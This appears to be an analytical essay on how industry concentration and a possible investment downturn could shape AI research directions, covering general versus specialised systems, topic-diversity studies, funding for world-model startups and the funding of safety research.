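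Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that human brains are general, since with enough time, memory and data a person could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Both sides have a point, but they disagree mostly about what "general" means, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle whether a laboratory should train one broad system or ten narrow ones.

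A more practical objection is that general methods have often beaten specialised ones. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to beat leading specialised programs at chess, shogi and Go. Language models now do much of the work that used to need separate programs for translation, summarising or answering questions. A researcher who aimed only to improve translation might never have built them.

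Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but distinguish building knowledge of a subject into a system from specializing the system in that subject. They say a future protein-folding system may need less built-in biochemistry but will still do better if it works only on proteins. This is reasonable for a task as valuable and well defined as protein folding, but less convincing for office work, where one job involves many small tasks and a separate specialized system for each would be a nuisance.

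Neither goal has a clearly better record, and a laboratory's stated goal seems to be a poor guide to what it will discover. Google researchers developed the transformer, the general method behind today's language models, while working on the specialised problem of translation. AlphaFold, the best example of a successful specialised system, came from DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI.

### How concentrated the research has become

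The best-known study of industry's influence is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. According to MIT Sloan, it shows that companies are taking the lead in basic AI research, which universities used to dominate, and influencing its direction.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
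| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, held benchmark records | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Ahmed said in a Financial Times report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete. All these figures predate ChatGPT's effect on investment, and the gap in resources has almost certainly grown. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to AI. The five hyperscalers now spend more than that on property and equipment in a day. Paper counts have become a worse measure of industry's influence because the leading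 companies publish less than they did.

Industry could dominate the field and still pursue a wide range of ideas. To check, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers from a large public archive into several hundred topics and measured how varied the topics were. One of their three measures, Rao-Stirling diversity, is in essence

$$D=\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

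where $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is larger when they rarely appear in the same paper. With just two topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives 0.5 and a 90–10 split gives 0.18.

By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The result held up reasonably well when Klinger and colleagues changed how they chose the papers and identified the topics. Diversity stopped rising five years before ChatGPT came out, which counts against blaming the current boom.

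Papers with company authors were less varied than other papers on every measure. They concentrated on deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, and dealt less with health, ethics or older AI methods. But when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, the difference between companies and others was statistically clear in only five of 18 regressions. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. Prestigious universities may therefore do little to offset the narrow focus of company research.

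*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found similar growth outside the elite conferences, with language-model research at a Brazilian AI conference rising from nothing before 2020 to 19% by 2024.

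Even so, the number of papers without such a keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Some of these probably use language models without listing them as a keyword, so the true growth is smaller. Some older topics stopped growing. At ACL, the main conference on language research, papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers 22 conferences, also finds that translation has levelled off while work on safety, AI agents and multimodal reasoning has grown. Most work on agents relies on language models, so research can spread to new topics while depending more heavily on one technology.

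The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to van der Weij, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

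The survey has several weaknesses. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies. Respondents could choose which themes to answer, and only 36% answered the questions for another chapter of the AAAI report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the same share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on about 170 people's answers. Respondents also answered before GPT-5 was released, and the question was only about scaling, while developers have since added new training methods and memory.

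Klinger and colleagues review economic models that explain why so many researchers work on the dominant approach when so many doubt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of work on language models reliably produces results worth 3, while an unusual idea has a 5% chance of producing results worth 100. The unusual idea is worth 5 on average, so society should prefer it. But if others can copy a success, the researcher might keep only 40% of its value, which is 2 on average, and will sensibly choose language models. Cheap software, suitable chips and colleagues who know the method add to the advantage of language models.

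### Money for other approaches

Besides language models, investors are funding several new companies that work on world models, which predict how an environment will change so that a system can plan its actions. World Labs, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, announced $230 million in funding in September 2024 and about $1 billion more in February 2026. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced about $1 billion in March 2026. His paper with Goldfeder recommends world models, so he has a commercial interest in its advice.

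David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by reinforcement from their own experience instead of from human text. The company announced about $1.1 billion in funding in April 2026.

Together these companies have raised a little over $3 billion, about 4% of what Anthropic raised in its flotation alone. The boom therefore funds more than one approach, although nearly all the money goes to one. A billion dollars is enough for many experiments but less than Casado's estimate of the cost of training one leading model. These companies can therefore test their ideas, but they could not yet scale them up to compete.

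The approaches also differ less sharply than they used to. Language-model developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, and some of the world models that Goldfeder and colleagues praise, such as Genie 2, come from Google DeepMind. Khanbayov and Kurban also list world models among the topics they think might take off between 2026 and 2028. When they tested their method on earlier years, only 27% of the topics they picked with it took off, though this was twice the rate for topics in general.

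### Where research might go in a downturn

A funding downturn could push research toward cheaper models and products that sell. A laboratory short of cash can use its chips to serve customers instead of running experiments, and put researchers to work on cutting costs. American laboratories show little sign of this yet. Chinese developers already favour smaller, cheaper models, and Stuart Russell told the Hindustan Times in February 2026 that China seemed to be moving away from a race to AGI and toward practical applications. But a chip shortage and government policy could explain both the preference for smaller models and the apparent shift, so they are weak evidence of what a lack of money would do.

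The best early sign that a laboratory is turning from research to products would be a fall in the share of its computing that goes to research, but companies rarely publish that figure. Outsiders could watch for a laboratory that postpones its next large model while releasing cheaper versions of the current one, though a delay for safety reasons would look similar. A turn to products would harm research less in AI than in many other fields, because the models that companies sell often advance basic research too.

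A downturn might instead revive neglected approaches. Chips would become cheaper, researchers would leave struggling companies, and language models would lose some of their prestige. Haigh thinks a similar shift helped probabilistic methods after the expert-systems boom. The AAAI survey suggests that many researchers would be willing to try other approaches, and Ahmed's interviews suggest that some have projects they abandoned and could return to.

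The present evidence mostly points the other way. The companies pursuing alternatives raised their money during a boom, and investors in earlier slumps avoided young companies that needed many more rounds of funding. There was no surplus of chips this autumn either, since Amazon was raising the price of renting old ones. Any surplus chips would also suit some ideas better than others. Klinger and colleagues describe a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because the available machines happen to suit it. Today's AI chips suit neural networks, including world models, but would be much less useful for a system based on logical rules.

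The first sign of a revival would be a fall in rental prices for older chips over several months. The next would be large experiments by new groups outside the main laboratories. More papers on world models would not be enough to show a revival, because Khanbayov and Kurban's method already points to growth in that area without any downturn.

The third possibility is that research concentrates in the few firms that can still pay for it. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects survivors such as Google to hire researchers from failing rivals and take over their nearly finished data centres. The commenter estimates that revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would support training computers drawing two to four gigawatts by 2030, and another two to four gigawatts to serve customers. Several technology companies earn far more revenue than that from their older businesses.

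This account has the most evidence so far. During the autumn decline, the hyperscalers kept increasing their spending while OpenAI had to accept a smaller funding round. The clearest sign that the process it describes had begun would be a hyperscaler buying a weakened laboratory or its data-centre sites.

A field with fewer companies could still pursue as many approaches. In Klinger and colleagues' data, organisations that published more also covered more topics, and Google DeepMind already works on both language and world models. But one company's managers can end several lines of research at once, whereas in a field with many independent funders, researchers can seek support elsewhere for a rejected idea.

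These outcomes could follow one another. Laboratories exposed to the downturn would probably turn to products within months, and stronger firms would buy what the weaker ones could not keep. Other approaches would take longer to revive, because researchers need time to change fields and produce results that attract investors.

### Safety research

Research on making advanced AI safe, including alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), depends on AI companies more than most other research does, because studying the most capable models requires access that the companies control. METR, for example, could report on the pace of research at Anthropic only because the company shared its data.

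Many safety researchers also work inside the laboratories, where their jobs depend on the company's finances and priorities. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* points out that OpenAI has already closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI did this during a boom, so a company can close such a team even when money is plentiful. A laboratory at risk of failing would have another reason to cut work that brings in no revenue, though it would also have reason to keep any safety work its customers or regulators require.

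Safety groups outside the companies rely heavily on a few donors, which makes them vulnerable. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these groups, traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and the convicted crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, but concentrated funding doesn't show that the public's distrust is insincere.

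Much of these donors' wealth is in technology shares. Moskovitz's foundation appears to still have investments in Meta, and other donors own stakes in Anthropic. If half of a donor's wealth is in AI shares and those shares halve in value, the donor loses a quarter of their wealth, and more if the rest of the market falls too. The effect depends on which shares a donor owns, since Anthropic's did much better than most technology shares this autumn. A crash might also make researchers and computing cheaper, so each dollar would buy more.

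Loss of credibility could do more lasting damage. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a crash, people would dismiss warnings about AGI as a way of selling shares, funders and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would choose other careers. It advises safety researchers to prepare by pointing to harm that AI systems already cause, working more closely with AI ethics researchers, and criticising companies that used AGI as marketing.

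The essay also claims that a bubble would prove language models were not a quick path to AGI. This contradicts its own observation that AI could transform the economy even if AI companies fail to make money from it, for instance because cheap copies hold down their prices. Investors could lose a fortune while the technology was still advancing quickly. In that case, it would be a serious mistake for people to dismiss the warnings after a crash, or for safety researchers to relax because they expected more time.

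*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts nearly the opposite political effect. With less money and more problems, AI companies would find it harder to resist regulation, and public anger about wasted investment would help the people who want to restrict them. The effect would depend largely on whether the public blamed the companies or the people who had warned about the technology. The votes against data centres in November suggest that restrictions can win support without mention of AGI, but voters worried about water and electricity bills will not necessarily want to pay for alignment research.

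A downturn could still increase the total amount of safety work done before AGI arrives, if it delays AGI by enough. If a crash cut the amount of safety work each year by a third, the time remaining would have to grow by at least half to make up for it. For example, if AGI had been six years away, the delay would have to be at least three years. This assumes that every year of work is equally useful. If AGI were delayed because it needed a different kind of system, some of the work on today's language models would not carry over.
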